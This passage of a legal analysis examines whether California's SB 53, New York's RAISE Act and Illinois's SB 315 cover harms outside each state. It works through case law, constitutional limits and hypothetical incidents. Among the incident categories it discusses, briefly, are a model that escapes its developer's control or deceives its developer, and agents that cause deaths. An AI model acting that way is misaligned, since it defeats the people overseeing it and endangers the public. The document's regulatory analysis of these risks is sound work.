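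New York's presumption against applying its law outside the state appears most clearly in *Global Reins. Corp.-U.S. Branch v Equitas Ltd*, a dispute about London insurance. In the 1990s, Lloyd's of London, a market of competing underwriting groups, faced ruinous claims on old policies and handed their management to a new company, Equitas. The New York branch of a German reinsurer sued under the state's antitrust law, the Donnelly Act, complaining that Equitas paid grudgingly because it no longer had to compete for customers. The branch lost mainly because it had not alleged that anyone had power over the worldwide market. But Chief Judge Lippman (2012) also cited the "established presumption" and added that the Donnelly Act would not reach a foreign conspiracy without "a very close nexus" to injured competition in New York.

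This helps the in-state reading because the court made the statute's reach depend on harm in New York. But the branch's claim failed even though it had alleged a loss there, because the injury had to be of the kind the statute exists to prevent and closely connected to the forbidden conduct. Lippman also stressed that the decision placed no new limit on the Donnelly Act, and that cases testing the outer limits of both state and federal antitrust law were rare.

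### Illinois

Of these cases, *Graham v. General U.S. Grant Post* (1969) is the closest to the developer's argument. Taverns in Galena, Illinois, allegedly sold liquor to Jack Schleicher, who then drove into Wisconsin and hit Mabel Graham with his car. Both lived in Illinois. The Illinois Dram Shop Act let "every person who is injured" by an intoxicated person sue the seller, without specifying where the injury had to occur. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the act did not cover injuries outside Illinois.

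Here the defendants acted entirely within Illinois, the victim lived there, and the statute used the broadest possible term for victims, "every person." Only the harm occurred outside Illinois, and that was enough to defeat the claim. If "every person" in that statute means every person injured in Illinois, a developer can fairly ask why "people" in SB 315 should be read more broadly.

The court had reasons specific to the Dram Shop Act, though. Appellate courts had interpreted the act this way since 1950, and the legislature had amended it several times without objecting. Liability under the act was also unusually harsh, since a tavern owner and the building's landlord could both owe damages without being at fault. Judges have good reason to read such a law narrowly. Under SB 315, by contrast, counting a death toward the threshold does not make anyone liable for it.

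In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court said that a statute is presumed to have no effect outside Illinois unless its express provisions show a "clear intent" to the contrary. Policyholders from across the country had sued the Illinois-based insurer under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, alleging that it concealed the poor quality of the replacement parts it specified for damaged cars. The act covered commerce "directly or indirectly affecting the people of this State", a phrase judges had interpreted in so many ways that the court declared it ambiguous. To resolve the ambiguity, the court relied partly on the presumption and partly on a senator's remarks from 1973.

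The court still had to decide where a transaction occurs when its parts are in several states. It found the approach in *Goshen* too narrow, because if most of a fraud takes place in Illinois and only the deception or injury occurs elsewhere, it makes little sense to call the whole fraud an out-of-state event. It held that the act applies if the circumstances of the transaction occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Michael Avery's transaction did not meet this test, because he lived in Louisiana, and his accident, his dealings with State Farm's people and his car repairs all took place there. State Farm had devised its claims policy in Illinois, but that alone did not bring him within the act.

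*Avery* therefore gives the developer a demanding presumption but rejects the idea that the place of injury alone is decisive. Its test is also hard to apply to a risk, which has no transaction to locate. After an actual disaster, a court could weigh where people died against where the developer built the model and where someone misused it. If the development and misuse happened mostly in Illinois, deaths in Ohio could still pass the test. The court found support for its broader test in a clause requiring judges to construe the Consumer Fraud Act liberally. SB 315 has no such clause, so a later court might read it more narrowly.

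### Counting a death and regulating it

In most of these cases, the court located a particular event, and that event was usually part of what the defendant had done.

| Case | In the enacting state | Elsewhere | What the court mainly looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| *North Alaska Salmon* (California, 1916) | Main office, hiring | Work and injury | Place of injury |
| *Graham* (Illinois, 1969) | Sale of liquor | Car accident | Place of injury |
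| *Goshen* (New York, 2002), Florida plaintiff | Alleged origin of the scheme | Sale of the policy | Place of the deceptive transaction |
| *Avery* (Illinois, 2005), Louisiana plaintiff | Claims policy | Claim, repair and any loss | Place of the claims process as a whole |
| *Sullivan* (California, 2011), out-of-state work | Decision to classify staff as exempt | Overtime work | Place of the failure to pay |
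| *Global Reinsurance* (New York, 2012) | Plaintiff's branch and its loss | Alleged conspiracy | Link between the conspiracy and competition in New York |

Only the cannery and tavern decisions depended on where the injury happened, and in both the injury made the defendant owe money. The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't make anyone owe money for an injury. Including deaths in Ohio in what a framework covers imposes no new duty on anyone in Ohio and changes no rule of Ohio law.

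This also removes a major concern in the older cases, that applying one state's law would override another's. California's compensation scheme replaced every other form of liability, so applying it in Alaska would have overridden Alaska's own accident law. In *Goshen*, the court was concerned about interfering with other states' consumer laws. Requiring a company to publish a paragraph about pandemics on its website leaves Ohio free to regulate AI, compensate victims and prosecute anyone who releases a pathogen.

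If the presumption against extraterritoriality applied to every general word in these acts, it would also limit revenue and computing to what is inside the state, because the legislatures did not specify where a large developer must earn its revenue or run its computers. Hardly anyone would argue that only revenue from Californians counts in California, or that a model trained in a Texas data center used no computing for the purposes of SB 53. Revenue and computing are facts that help determine who has duties and what those duties cover, and so is the number of people a model might kill. A developer could answer that preventing deaths is the purpose of the act, while revenue is only a way of sorting companies. That difference is real, but it concerns what the legislature cared about most, and the findings in SB 53, like its definition of catastrophic risk, do not single out harm in California.

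The in-state reading would change little for safety frameworks, because a company can rarely predict where a disaster would happen. If its model is available nationwide, a material risk of 60 deaths somewhere will usually include a risk of 60 deaths in California. The company would have to address the danger under either reading, unless it had reason to think the harm could occur only outside California.

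Incident reports are different because the location of the harm is known by then. California has about 12% of the US population, New York 6% and Illinois 4%. If the victims of an attack were spread across the country in proportion to population, the attack would have to kill or seriously injure more than 400 people to cross an in-state threshold in California, more than 800 in New York and more than 1,200 in Illinois. A disaster confined to one city in another state would not cross the threshold, however many people it killed or injured.

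The presumption also fits reports better than frameworks, because an event outside the state creates a new obligation to report, with a deadline and a possible fine. This is closer to Anderson's injury, which would have created a debt in San Francisco. A court could adopt the in-state reading for reports alone, but only by giving the same definition two meanings. Otherwise, it would have to narrow the frameworks as well.

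The argument's strength varies by state. It is weakest in California, where a court may infer a wider reach from an act's purpose and subject matter, and where section 5(b) of SB 53 calls for liberal construction. The act's subject matter strongly supports that inference, since it concerns software that people can use anywhere and disasters such as pandemics. New York's courts would have to decide whether section 1425 already answers the territorial question. If it does, there is little left for a presumption to settle. In Illinois, the developer can rely on *Graham*, which requires express language for a statute to reach beyond the state, and on the act's lack of a general scope clause. An Illinois court might well take the argument seriously, at least about reports.

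Even there, the developer would have to explain why the place of the deaths matters more than the place of its own failure to comply. In *Sullivan* the court looked to where the unlawful act itself, the failure to pay, took place, rather than where headquarters made the decision. The corresponding act under these laws is a failure to publish or send a document. If a company in Texas does not send a required report to Illinois and people die in Ohio, the failure could be located in Texas, where its staff did nothing, or in Illinois, where the report did not arrive, but hardly in Ohio.

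## The view that the developer's conduct, not the victim, must be tied to the state

If a failure to send a report occurs in the state that should have received it, a frontier developer anywhere in the world could break California's law without ever doing business there. Hardly anyone would defend that result, so something has to limit who owes the duties. The conduct-based reading applies the duties only to conduct or models connected to the enacting state. It doesn't restrict where the victims are, so deaths in Ohio or France count toward the harm threshold.

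New York's legislature wrote this rule into the RAISE Act. Section 1425 limits the Act to models with a connection to New York, and nothing in the Act requires the victims to have one. California's SB 53 has no such section, so a court there would have to derive the limit from the presumption against extraterritoriality. An Illinois court would have to do the same for everything in SB 315 except the disclosure statement.

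A developer could object that a judge who reads "in California" into the rules on developers could equally read it into the word "people". California's highest court faced much the same choice in a case about share prices, and its decision supports the conduct-based reading.

### Investors outside California

The California Supreme Court's *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999) concerned a San Jose company that made graphics hardware and modems. Its shares rose from just under $20 in April 1995 to over $40 that December, and a stock offering in November raised more than $94 million. In June 1996 the company disclosed that it would make a loss, and its shares fell to about $9. Joanne Pass, who had bought 800 shares a month earlier, sued on behalf of buyers throughout the United States. She alleged that the company and its executives had inflated the price with false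 statements while selling their own shares.

Section 25400 of California's Corporations Code makes it unlawful for any person "in this state" to manipulate the market for a stock. Section 25500 makes the manipulator liable to "any other person" who traded at an affected price. The company argued that "in this state" applied to the trades as well, so that only people who had bought or sold in California could sue.

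The court disagreed by five votes to two. Justice Baxter wrote for the majority that the phrase requires the manipulation, but not the victims' trades, to take place in California. A false statement made to induce trading violated the section even if nobody then bought a share. In neighboring sections, the legislature had referred to buying or selling a security "in this state" when it wanted the sale itself to occur in California, but it had not put those three words into section 25500.

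SB 53 has a similar structure. A company can commit most violations without anyone being hurt, and the people whose deaths count toward the threshold are in the same position as Pass's fellow investors. SB 53 also goes less far, since it doesn't let these victims collect damages, as the investors could.

Adobe Systems, in a brief supporting Diamond Multimedia, raised the presumption against extraterritoriality and cited the Alaska cannery case. Baxter answered that courts had never applied the presumption to a person's right to damages for an unlawful act committed in California. For example, people injured in other states by a defective product made in California can sue its manufacturer. In a footnote, he described the presumption as one against covering "conduct occurring in a foreign jurisdiction", and noted that both the wrongful act and the injury in the cannery case had occurred elsewhere.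 If he is right, the presumption would limit which developers SB 53 binds without affecting the meaning of "people". His account also greatly weakens the cannery case, which is otherwise one of the better precedents for the in-state reading.

The securities case is an imperfect match for SB 53. The securities statute contained the words "in this state", and the court only had to decide what they modified. SB 53 has no such phrase. In addition, Baxter discussed the presumption in response to an outside brief, after he had already decided the case on the statute's text.

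Justice Brown dissented, joined by Justice Chin. She quoted a 1968 letter from Harold Marsh, a law professor who was reporter for the committee that drafted the securities law. Marsh wrote that the committee wanted to protect California investors while recognizing "that California cannot rule the United States". Brown also cited Proposition 211, which voters had rejected by three to one in 1996. The measure would have added a nearly identical provision without the words "in this state". Brown asked why anyone had needed that provision if the existing law already allowed nationwide suits.

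The majority declined to rely on the drafting history because it found the text clear. A court reading SB 53 would have more reason to consult that law's drafting history. But neither side is likely to find a letter as useful as Marsh's, since the committee papers do not cover where victims must be.

Baxter restated the holding in a companion case, the California Supreme Court's *StorMedia Inc. v. Superior Court (Werczberger)*. The California Court of Appeal (2014) later considered whether any manipulation of Overstock's share price had taken place in California. Three of the four defendants won without a trial. The claim against the fourth, Merrill Lynch Professional Clearing Corporation, survived because some evidence, "although slight", indicated that the firm had effected a series of transactions in the state. Under the conduct-based reading, California's attorney general would also need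 evidence of what a developer did in California.

None of this binds courts in other states. New York's courts hardly need it because they have section 1425. In Illinois, the tavern case, *Graham*, weighs against this view, while *Avery* is more helpful to the state.

### Where a developer's acts take place

A developer violates SB 53 by failing to meet the duties that follow from training or deploying a model, not by training or deploying it. A court that looks for where the violation occurred, as *Sullivan* suggests it should, may therefore identify a different place than a court that looks for where the model came from.

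The difference hardly matters for a company in San Francisco whose staff start the training run, decide on the release, write the framework and file the reports in California. Its computers may be in several other states, but the definition in AGORA's copy of SB 53 covers a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which suggests that the test is who started the run rather than where the chips are.

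| | San Francisco company | Austin company with users in California | Paris company with no users in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | California | Texas | France |
| Making the model available | California and wherever its users are | Texas and wherever its users are, including California | France and wherever its users are |
| Writing and following the framework | California | Texas | France |
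| Publishing documents online | California | Texas, for readers anywhere | France, for readers anywhere |
| Sending incident reports | Within California | From Texas to California | From France to California, if it owes any |

The Austin company is a harder case because it "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, and when that party is in Fresno, part of the act arguably takes place in California. The transparency report is due no later than deployment, so a company that offers a new model to Californians without publishing a report has broken the rule partly through something it did in their state.

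The securities law in *Diamond Multimedia* expressly treated an offer as made in California if it originated there, or if the seller directed it there and it arrived. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, but the California Supreme Court did not need one to decide when a false statement is made in the state. Baxter wrote that a statement is made there if it is "made by a person in California or is willfully disseminated in California". That would cover an Austin company that tells its California customers that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, when it knows that the model can.

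Other duties have less to do with customers. A large developer must have a framework whether or not it releases anything, and the regular summaries it sends the state concern models that its own staff use. Suppose the Austin company sells one model nationwide and keeps a stronger one in-house, with all the staff and computers for both in Texas. The scope clause in the New York State Senate's text applies model by model, so the act covers only the released model. A California court would have to decide whether the company or the model must be connected to the state. If a connection to the company is enough, California would receive risk summaries about a model used only in Texas because the developer sells Californians a different one. If the model itself must be connected, California would learn nothing about a system that outsiders cannot test.

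The choice of the model seems better to me in principle

, since the presumption concerns conduct and the company has done nothing with its in-house model in California.

The Paris company trains and releases its models in France and writes all its documents there. Anyone in Sacramento can read its website, and it could file a report through the online portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Neither fact can tie its conduct to California, because both are true of every developer in the world. Whether the law reaches the company is less obvious if it publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. It has then made the model available to third parties in California, although it has no customers there and may not know who downloads the weights. Blocking downloads from the state would strengthen its argument that the law doesn't apply.

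New York's test is easy to meet. A model could count as "developed" partly in the state if a few engineers in a Manhattan office worked on it. Section 1425 also doesn't specify who must operate the model. The disclosure rule in section 1428 applies to a large developer that itself develops, deploys or operates a model in New York, while section 1425 applies to models that "are" operating there. A thief who ran a stolen model on a server in Buffalo might bring the model within the act even if its developer had never offered it to a New Yorker. The state's new AI office could clarify this, since section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the article.

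California has no comparable shortcut, because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes and the legislature would have to enact any territorial limit. The department must recommend updates to the definition of "frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and it invites public input through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider, among other factors, whether a company can tell before training or deploying a model that the definition will cover the company. That factor favors a connection the company controls, such as where it works or whom it serves, over one that depends on where a disaster happens.

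For models on general sale, these problems should be rare if developers deploy them in all three states, as Davis Wright Tremaine expects.

### Four incidents

The readings are easiest to compare by asking whether a developer must report a particular event as a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

**An attack in Texas.** Suppose a San Francisco company's model gives a customer expert-level help in making a nerve agent, which kills 60 people in Houston. Under the unlimited reading, the company must report the attack to California, New York and Illinois. Under the in-state reading, it need not report to any of them, even California, where it built the model, because nobody died in those states. No other clause requires a report, because nobody stole the model and it neither escaped control nor deceived its developer.

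Under the conduct-based reading, the company must report to California, where it built the model, and to New York if people there can use it. Whether it must report to Illinois is less certain, because the model's only connection to that state is its users. A court that asked, as in *Avery*, whether the events occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois could easily find that they did not.

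**A cyberattack on hospitals abroad.** The same company's model, running as an autonomous agent, disables hospital systems in Germany, and 70 patients die. The results under the three readings are the same as for Houston. In *Diamond Multimedia*, the court explained that the presumption exists to prevent clashes between different countries' laws, and it saw no potential for a clash where the wrongful act took place in California. Reporting the German deaths to California would not interfere with German law either.

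The details of the attack could matter more than its location. If a criminal gang directed the model at every step, the deaths would not meet the definition under any of the readings, because the model would neither have acted without human oversight nor have escaped control. The harm must also come from a "single incident", which none of the acts defines. A company could argue that attacks on five hospitals over a month were five incidents.

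Under the unlimited and conduct-based readings, 51 dead or seriously injured people anywhere are enough. The conduct-based reading also requires the model to have its connection to the state. Under the in-state reading, if victims are spread across the United States in proportion to population, a state can expect 51 of them when the national toll reaches 51 divided by the state's share of the US population. Current Census Bureau estimates give the following results.

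| | Share of US population | National toll at which 51 in-state victims are expected | In-state victims expected from a national toll of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 11.5% | About 440 | 58 |
| New York | 5.9% | About 870 | 29 |
| Illinois | 3.7% | About 1,370 | 19 |

An attack with 500 victims would therefore probably require a report only to California. These figures are averages, so with 440 victims nationwide, the chance that at least 51 are in California is only about even. A 95% chance would require roughly 550 victims nationwide for California, 1,100 for New York and 1,700 for Illinois, assuming that each victim is an independent random draw from the population. Victims of real disasters cluster geographically, so these numbers are only a rough guide to scale. Dividing the $1 billion property threshold by each state's share of the US population gives national losses of about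 $9 billion for California, $17 billion for New York and $27 billion for Illinois.

**A model trained elsewhere and never offered in the state.** A London company trains a model and sells it only in Europe. A customer there uses it to make a pathogen and releases it in Los Angeles, killing 60 people. Under the unlimited reading, which follows the bare words of SB 53, the company must report the incident. It must also report under the in-state reading, because the victims were in California and that reading does not limit which developers are bound. Under the conduct-based reading, the company has no duty to report.

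| Must the developer report to California? | Unlimited reading | In-state reading | Conduct-based reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 killed in Houston, San Francisco model | Yes | No | Yes |
| 70 killed in Germany, San Francisco model | Yes | No | Yes |
| 500 victims across the US, San Francisco model | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| 60 killed in Los Angeles, London model not offered in California | Yes | Yes | No |

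The last result is uncomfortable because the developer knows things about its model that the police and the public do not. California would almost certainly learn of 60 deaths in Los Angeles, and members of the public can report critical safety incidents too, but neither source would supply that information. A court could avoid the problem by accepting deaths in California as a sufficient connection. That would work for incident reports, which a company sends after the event, but not for frameworks, because the London company could not know that it needed one until people had died. New York's wording leaves less room for that reading, since section 1425 requires the model itself to have been developed, deployed or operating in the state.

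### Which duties depend on the reading

The victims' location rarely affects what a company must do before a disaster, because a model that could help someone kill 50 Texans could usually help someone kill 50 Californians. The exceptions are dangers confined to one place, such as those from a model that runs a single Texas city's water system.

A risk must be "material" to count under the acts, but none of them specifies how likely it must be. A company could therefore argue that a risk is material nationally but not in a single state such as Illinois. Suppose it puts the annual chance that someone will use its model to kill about 60 people in one American town at 1 in 1,000, with every American equally likely to be a target. The annual chance of such an attack is then about 1 in 8,700 in California and about 1 in 27,000 in Illinois. The argument fails for pandemics and other disasters large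 enough to cause more than 50 casualties in every big state.

The company's connection to the state matters much more at this stage because it determines whether the company needs a framework at all. That connection also affects employees. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage these risks, without specifying where they must work. A company can meet its duty to inform them by posting a notice in "any workplace" it maintains, provided remote workers receive one too. If a San Francisco company fired a safety researcher in its Austin office for warning California's attorney general, a court applying the conduct-based reading would have to decide whether the retaliation took place at headquarters or in Texas.

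After a disaster, the location of the victims can decide whether the company must report some kinds of incident. The clause on deception requires no injury, so the victims' location doesn't matter, as with the advance duties. The clause on loss of control does not depend on the threshold. If the agent in the German example had escaped its developer's control, the first death would have been enough to require a report under either reading that counts victims abroad.

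A court that adopted the in-state reading would probably have to apply it to that clause too, requiring the injured person to be in the state. This would make little difference when victims are scattered across the country. If 60 victims were spread randomly across the US population, the chance that none was in California would be below 1 in 1,000, though for Illinois it would be about 10%. But a loss of control that killed people only in another state would go unreported.

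The location of the harm matters here partly because of a late concession. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists, among the changes made for opponents, narrowing certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". A company has to ask where someone was hurt if its duty to report depends on an injury, but not if it must report every theft of a model's weights.

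The reporting deadline also depends on which reading applies. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred, and New York's rule is similar. If victims anywhere count, the 72 hours can begin with the 51st casualty. If only victims in Illinois count, the period begins when the company has reason to think that 51 victims were in the state, and sorting the victims of a national attack by state could take weeks. A cautious company would report without waiting. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the company can amend them later.

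Illinois's annual audit is unlikely to expose a company that counts only local victims, because the audit covers only the duties in section 10 of the act, and the duty to report incidents is in section 15. But a company's framework must address how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework commits the company to reporting any event with more than 50 casualties, wherever they occur, the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking that commitment even if a court later decides that "people" means people in Illinois.

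## The view that the Constitution permits these laws

A developer that loses every argument about a law's wording can still claim that the Constitution bars the state from regulating it. Defenders of the three laws would rely mainly on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let California keep banning pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. Critics of state AI laws wrote much of what lawyers have published about the decision and those laws, but the opinion and the statutes provide material for a defense.

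### A ban on selling pork

In November 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12. The measure forbids the sale in California of whole pork from a breeding pig, or its immediate offspring, if the breeding pig's enclosure kept it from lying down, standing up, extending its limbs or turning around. It applies wherever the farm is. Supporters objected to farms that kept pregnant pigs in metal crates for 16 weeks at a time, and argued that crowding made the meat less safe.

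The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued. California imports almost all of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would at first bear most of the cost. The groups estimated that production costs would rise by 9.2%, or over $13 a pig, and that farmers would need $290 million to $348 million in new capital. Processors cut up each pig and send the parts to different buyers around the country, so California's pork is hard to keep separate. The groups argued that farmers would have to follow California's rules even if most of the meat went elsewhere, and that California was therefore in effect controlling farms in Indiana and North Carolina.

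The groups conceded, however, that Proposition 12 put the same burdens on California's own farmers. That was a large concession, because the dormant commerce clause forbids discrimination against outsiders more clearly than it forbids anything else.

The trial court dismissed the complaint without hearing evidence. The federal appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court affirmed five to four. Because the case ended so early, the justices assumed the groups' factual claims were true and asked only whether they would amount to a violation.

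### The "almost per se" rule

The groups mainly argued that the dormant commerce clause contains a second prohibition, separate from the one on discrimination. It would cover every state law with the "practical effect of controlling commerce outside the State". They called it an "almost per se" rule, meaning that courts should strike down nearly all such laws without weighing their burdens and benefits. They drew the rule from three decisions about the prices of milk, liquor and beer.

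In *Baldwin v. G. A. F. Seelig* (1935), New York guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price and barred milk from other states unless the farmers there had received at least as much, so they could not undercut New York's farmers. In *Brown-Forman Distillers v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986), New York required distillers to affirm every month that their prices in the state were no higher than their prices elsewhere. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), Connecticut required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that they charged no more in Connecticut than in neighboring states.

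The Court struck down all three laws, using some broad language. In *Healy*, for example, it criticized state laws that control commerce wholly outside the state's borders. The pork producers read that language to cover Proposition 12.

Justice Gorsuch, who wrote for the Court in *Ross*, thought the challengers had read too much into a few sentences. Each of the three laws favored local interests by tying prices inside the state to prices outside it. New York's milk law worked like a tariff. Connecticut's beer law applied only to interstate sellers and discouraged residents from crossing the border to shop. Gorsuch concluded that the earlier justices had objected to this effect on competition, not to every law that changes what people do in another state. The Court had already read *Baldwin* and *Healy* this narrowly in a 2003 case about prescription drugs.

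Gorsuch also thought the producers' rule would put long-accepted laws in doubt and give judges no useful way to decide which should survive. Many state laws, "maybe most", influence behavior elsewhere. High income taxes lead people and companies to move, and environmental rules affect where manufacturers build factories. Libel, securities, franchise and injury laws also have effects across state lines.

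All nine justices rejected it. Chief Justice Roberts, who disagreed with the outcome, agreed with the majority on this point in an opinion that three others joined. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) described the decision as narrowing the doctrine. Critics of far-reaching state laws agree. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025), for instance, criticizes a "significant retreat" by the courts.

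A frontier AI law passed in New York or Illinois will probably change what companies do in Texas. This is the simplest objection to such laws, but after *Ross* it is not enough to make them unconstitutional.

### How the justices divided over balancing

As a fallback, the producers asked the Court to weigh the law's burdens against its benefits under *Pike*. Five justices agreed that judges have used this test mostly to detect hidden protectionism. In *Pike* itself, Arizona had ordered that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there, which would have forced one company to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. Another group of cases concerned state rules that obstructed trucks and trains. Proposition 12 resembled neither kind of law, but the majority did not rule out other kinds of *Pike* claims.

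Past that point, no line of reasoning had five votes. The justices disagreed about whether a judge can weigh a moral objection to cruelty against farmers' costs, and about whether the producers had alleged a burden substantial enough to justify any weighing.

| Justices | Can a court weigh these benefits and costs? | Did the complaint allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
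| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the appeals court |

Six justices thought that courts could do the balancing, and five thought that the producers had adequately alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because only four justices agreed with them on both points.

The four who found no substantial burden relied on *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running gas stations. The state had no oil producers, so the law fell entirely on outsiders, but the Court upheld it because it only moved business from some outside companies to others. Gorsuch applied the same reasoning to pork. Farmers could give all their pigs more room, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and competitors would take up any business they lost. In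 his view, the clause protects the interstate market, not any company's preferred way of operating.

Roberts thought the producers had alleged much more than the cost of compliance. He stressed that the structure of the pork market would force California's rules on farmers who did not want to sell there. He distinguished this from ordinary cross-border effects and would have let the appeals court decide whether the burden was clearly excessive.

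It is unclear which of these views binds lower courts. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion from the venture capital firm a16z, appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina said there is an argument that the four-justice view on burden controls, even though five justices rejected it, because of the rule for finding the holding of a divided court. Justice Kavanaugh took that position in his opinion in *Ross*, but Justice Gorsuch wrote that the result depended equally on both grounds for dismissal.

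If the four-justice view controls, a frontier AI developer that complains only about having to change its procedures will probably lose at the outset. Otherwise, it has a better chance of reaching the stage where a court weighs the law's burdens against its benefits.

### What *Ross* left open

Gorsuch wrote that state borders still matter. He distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which a plurality had condemned an Illinois securities law for directly regulating transactions wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Proposition 12 differed because it covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California. He did not decide whether a law like the one in *MITE* violates the commerce clause or some other part of the Constitution.

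He did give two examples of overreach. A state may not exempt securities owned by another state's residents from that other state's taxes, and it may not prosecute another state's citizen for acts outside its borders that neither cause nor are intended to cause harm within the state. The Court has relied on the due process and full faith and credit clauses, among others, to settle such disputes, so a challenger could also invoke those clauses.

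Mezzina explained the gap with a variation on the pork case, in which California made it illegal to raise a pig inhumanely anywhere if the pork later reached California. He thought such a law would raise serious constitutional questions despite having some connection to California, because the state would be regulating farming in Iowa. Lawyers quoted in the American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* likewise call the status of such laws "less clear". Defenders of the frontier AI laws therefore have to show that these laws are more like the real Proposition 12 than like Mezzina's version.

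### Equal treatment and prices

The defenders have a strong argument that these laws do not discriminate against out-of-state companies. The duties depend on computing power and revenue, regardless of where a company is based. In California the burden falls heavily on local businesses, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. This makes it unlikely that the legislature was trying to protect local companies from outside competition.

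New York and Illinois have no comparable group of developers, so their laws fall mostly on out-of-state companies. But that was also true of Maryland's gas station law in *Exxon*. Unlike Arizona's order in *Pike*, none of the three acts requires a developer to move work into the state. The auditor that Illinois requires can also come from outside the state.

One provision does favor locals. Section 1426 in the New York State Senate's text exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities "in New York State". If Stanford trained a frontier model and offered it to New Yorkers, it would have duties that Columbia would not have for the same research. A challenger could call this discrimination on the face of the statute. The exemption matters little in practice, because most universities can't afford training on this scale and New York's commercial developers gain no advantage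 from it. A court that objected could also deal with the exemption alone and leave the rest of the act in force.

The three price cases are even less of a threat to the AI laws. None of the laws sets a price, requires a company to match one, or depends on the terms a company offers in other states. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the acts, but they divide that cost among the developers regardless of what anyone charges for a model.

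### Models offered in the state

Proposition 12 survived in large part because it regulated sales in California. Section 1425 gives New York a similar argument, because a company that offers a model in New York has chosen to enter that market. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on the a16z panel, pointed out that the pork producers broke California's law only through something that happened there. The same is true, at least in part, of a developer that releases a model to New Yorkers without publishing a transparency report.

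SB 53 is harder to defend on this ground because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted, it has no equivalent of section 1425. But Kedem also said that, to avoid a constitutional problem, courts may interpret a law written in general terms as covering only products deployed, used or sold in the state. That amounts to the conduct-based reading. California's high court endorsed the same approach in *Sullivan*, so the open questions in *Ross* are a reason to adopt that reading.

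William Jay, the panel's third member, objected to laws that bar a company from marketing a model until it has filed papers with a state. He saw this as requiring companies to get New York's or California's permission to do business in the rest of the country. The filing rules New York and Illinois enacted largely avoid this problem because they cover only activity in their own state.

California's transparency report is more vulnerable to Jay's objection. It is due by deployment, and the definition of "deploy" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), read literally, would cover a release only to customers in Ohio. But the company only has to publish information, not wait for California's approval. Jay himself said the burden of such filings might not be a huge obstacle if a court were only balancing costs against benefits.

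### What compliance costs

The defenders' strongest argument is probably that the AI laws burden commerce less than Proposition 12 does. Farmers have to rebuild barns to comply with Proposition 12, while developers can meet most of their duties under the AI laws by producing documents.

A company can also use much of the same writing in all three states. Each act allows it to meet the transparency report requirement by putting the report's contents in a model card, the document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

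| Duty | What would satisfy all three states |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | One document on the company's website, as detailed as New York requires |
| Transparency report | One model card, with its risk summaries in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires |
| Incident report | The same facts, sent to each state within 72 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | The same summary, normally sent to each state every three months |
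| Disclosure statement | Separate filings in New York and Illinois |
| Outside audit | One audit a year, for Illinois |

"One document" therefore fairly describes the framework but not everything a company must do. The audit is likely to be the largest extra expense.

The California legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily. Similarly, the pork producers had to concede that 28% of their industry had already moved to some form of group housing, and Gorsuch used this against them. If much of an industry already does most of what a law requires, it is harder to argue that the law will disrupt the market. Developers could reply that the acts make voluntary promises binding and penalize companies for breaking them. That is a burden, but each company decides what its own framework promises.

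If complying with all three laws cost a company $5 million a year, that would be about 1% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and far less for the biggest. The pork producers alleged a 9.2% increase in production costs, and four justices still found no substantial burden. A share of revenue is not the same measure as an increase in production costs, but the comparison suggests that a developer would struggle to show a heavier burden than the pork producers did.

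A state defending its law might have more success on the benefits side of the balance. Justice Barrett voted against the pork producers because she thought a court could not weigh a moral objection to animal cruelty against dollars. The AI laws aim to prevent deaths, injuries and property losses, and part of their harm threshold is set in dollars, so she might well consider their benefits easier to weigh. Justice Gorsuch would be less likely to, since he counted health among the interests that judges cannot compare with business costs. The state would then need to identify a local benefit, and the obvious one is the safety of its own residents, who use these models and could be among the victims. It is less clear whether a state may also count lives saved elsewhere.

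### Conflicts between states

States can also burden commerce by making incompatible demands. Roberts discussed *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), in which Illinois required an unusual kind of mudguard on trucks. A trucker arriving from a state with a different standard needed two to four hours to change the mudguards. Mezzina cited Iowa, which banned the 65-foot trailers that were standard in the rest of the Midwest, so drivers had to go around the state or transfer their loads to smaller trucks.

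A developer faces nothing like this at a state border. The definitions and framework topics are nearly identical in all three acts. Where the duties differ, a company can comply with all three by meeting the strictest version. For example, a report sent within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

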